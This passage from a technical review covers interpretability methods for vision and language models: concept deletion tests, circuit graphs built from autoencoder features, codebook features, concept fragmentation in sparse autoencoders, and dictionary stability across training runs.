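Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their concept contributions by deleting concepts from an image's activations, starting with the largest contribution, and rerunning the remaining layers. The weights change after every deletion, so this test isn't circular, whereas deleting a code from a count vector is. On 400 ImageNet photographs, the score and accuracy fell faster than when concepts were deleted in the order given by either of two other importance measures, especially in early layers. The contributions therefore rank the concepts well, but the test doesn't check whether the sizes of the contributions are right.

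Sobol indices, one of the two competitors, were at a disadvantage. They estimate importance by deleting many random combinations of concepts. With thousands of concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could use only 4 of the estimator's sampling designs, whereas earlier work with smaller dictionaries used 32. Even those 4 required more than 32,000 runs per image.

In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a small group of concepts that were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts encode the average feature vector, which an autoencoder normally handles with a constant. With constants banned, a few concepts had apparently taken its place. They contribute a lot to every score but explain nothing about a particular photograph. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed,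 and FaCT's ranking was still the best.

### Following features from layer to layer

Kim, Kim and colleagues tried to explain ordinary vision transformers without rebuilding them, using a method called the residual replacement model. They fitted an autoencoder to the patch vectors after every layer of three transformers: a ViT trained on labels, DINOv2 and CLIP. They then drew a graph whose nodes are the autoencoders' features and whose connections show how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Each layer also has a node for its reconstruction error, so the complete graph leaves nothing out.

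The connections in the graph are estimates of how much each feature contributes. The method multiplies gradients by how far a feature's activation is from its typical value, which approximates the effect of changing the feature. It also averages each feature over all patches, so the graph can show that "green" leads to "Granny Smith" but not where the green was in the image.

To explain a label, the method starts at the last layer, keeps the most important nodes, and works backwards to the nodes that affect them. Kim, Kim and colleagues call the result a circuit. In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, green colours appeared in the early layers, round shapes in layer 6, round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

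They measured how much of the class score remains when only the circuit is left active. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, and 100% would mean that the circuit accounts for the whole score.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random autoencoder features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Individual neurons, same search method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Autoencoder features, simpler search method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
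| Autoencoder features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The full method's circuits capture most of what determines the score. But a circuit can include error nodes, which nobody can interpret, so some of this success may come from them. One published circuit, for a feature that detects the left side of objects, includes an error node.

A second test was less favourable. Switching off a circuit's nodes in one layer reduced the activation of its nodes in later layers by 54 to 55% on average, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. The rest of the activation must have come through features outside the circuit, through the error, or through interactions that gradients do not capture.

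The most practical result comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which reports the effect of switching off one misleading feature in each of seven ImageNet classes. For example, many photographs of freight cars include graffiti, and the ViT's circuit for "freight car" contained a graffiti feature. After the features were switched off, a score for telling real members of the class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that searched the entire training set for such features reached 0.917. These corrections used a circuit from only one photograph per class, so an explanation doesn't have to be exact to help people correct a network.

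An autoencoder may not always be necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models' MLP layers, which process each position separately, are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's.

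In the vision results, by contrast, neurons did much worse than autoencoder features in the circuits, and 16 non-experts found the neurons harder to interpret in every layer. But Kim, Kim and colleagues seem to have used the individual numbers in the vector that passes from layer to layer, while Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside the MLP layers, so both findings may be right.

### Codes inside a language model

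Codebook features fall between using a single code and using a weighted mixture. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman introduced the method in 2023. As Stanford AI Lab describes it, each layer finds the few codes most similar to its feature vector and passes on their unweighted sum. A linear head on these codes would therefore still count them, with each patch adding one to each of several counts. In the actual models, further layers process the codes, so the output isn't linear in them.

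The first experiment used a task with a known hidden structure. A simulated machine moved between 100 states, each with ten possible successors. A transformer read each state as two digits, so "42, 95, 12" became 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2, and had to predict the next digit. After training with codebooks in every layer, it had a separate code for almost every state. When a code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state more than 97% of the time, while single neurons were much less precise.

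To test whether the model used these codes, the researchers replaced active codes with those for other states. The model's predictions changed to match the new states, which is strong evidence that the codes represented the states they appeared to represent. Similar evidence would be hard to get for photographs because nobody has a complete list of the features a vision model should find.

The method also worked in language models with more than 400 million parameters, where codes detected simple patterns, such as years beginning with "2", better than the best neurons did. However, many codes in the larger model had no obvious meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, codes often activated on a word near the relevant one, such as "the" instead of "found". A vision transformer would make the same kind of error if it activated the code for stripes on the grass beside a zebra.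 Stanford AI Lab leaves open whether the method carries over to images.

### One object in many fragments

Autoencoders often split what people would regard as one visual concept across several entries. An entry for "grass" may be inactive in parts of the middle of a lawn, where other entries are active instead. In an explanation, a contribution of 3.6 points from stripes might appear as three lines of 1.2 points each. The total would be correct, but an explanation that showed only the largest contributions could leave out all three.

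*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training objective, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of every photograph would not change the training loss, because each patch could keep the same entries. The objective therefore doesn't favour an entry that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. Ordinary clustering also treats each patch separately, so codebooks may fragment objects too.

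Mencattini and colleagues' alternative, Spatial-SAE, predicts part of each patch's description from its neighbours and uses further entries for the rest. The training loss encourages neighbouring patches to agree on the first part. They compared it with standard autoencoders on DINOv2's patch vectors. For each labelled category, such as ceiling or painting, they found the single entry that detected it best. With the TopK version, the best standard entries did on average 57.5% as well as a linear classifier trained for the category, and the best Spatial-SAE entries did 65.4% as well.

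The fix made the reconstruction worse, mostly in fine detail. It also weakens the link between a patch and its evidence, because the encoder computes the first part of a patch's description without using that patch. Making the entries cover whole objects may require accepting spatial leakage by design.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that the loss in reconstruction isn't a failure, because with a fixed number of active entries, the dictionary that reconstructs the features best may have entries that mix unrelated concepts. Their results mostly fit this view. On synthetic data with known concepts, three of four types of autoencoder recovered the concepts better in most or all trials after the change, but always reconstructed the data worse. The fourth type improved on both measures, so better concept recovery doesn't always require worse reconstruction.

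This conflict is a problem for both uses of a dictionary. A worse reconstruction leaves more of the original network unexplained and probably makes a network that runs through the dictionary less accurate. A dictionary that gives a better reconstruction may have entries that nobody can name.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) looks for two directions per concept without training for reconstruction. The network writes the concept into a feature vector along the writing direction, and the reading direction reads it out. Suppose a network writes "boat" along (1, 0), and unrelated changes in lighting move the vector along (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) reads "boat" without interference from the lighting, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. A researcher should use the reading direction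 to find the boat, and change the features along the writing direction to test how the boat affects the prediction.

Doumanoglou and colleagues find the reading directions by clustering and use the network's later layers to favour concepts that influence its predictions. In tests with synthetic data, the method recovered the correct pairs. On real networks, its concepts often scored substantially better on measures of interpretability than those of two older decomposition methods, but it is still uncertain which concepts a network uses.

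### Different dictionaries from different runs

Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders fitted to the same features can learn different dictionaries. Researchers measure this with a stability score, which is 1 if the two dictionaries are identical. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite a score of 0.5 from earlier work on TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. For their own dictionaries on DenseNet-121, they report 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in the last block. These higher scores don't show that FaCT is more stable, because they compare dictionaries with different numbers of active entries, and the underlying networks and data also differed from those in the earlier work.

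Low stability is a more serious problem when a dictionary is used to describe a network than when it is used to replace it. If one dictionary attributes a label to "stripes" and another to "high contrast" and "horse-like outline", they explain the same decision differently, and a small reconstruction error isn't enough to show which is right. When the network runs through the dictionary, each trained dictionary produces a different classifier, and each explanation can be exact for its own classifier. But an owner who retrains the dictionary has to audit its entries again, even if the accuracy stays the same.

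A newer type of autoencoder is designed to reduce the variation by keeping the dictionary vectors close to real feature vectors. The codes in a clustered codebook already meet a similar condition because each is an average of real feature vectors. However, clustering can also give different results from different starting points. Researchers can check how much this matters by fitting several dictionaries and looking for entries that recur. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found many of the same concepts across their settings, and even across different networks at similar depths.
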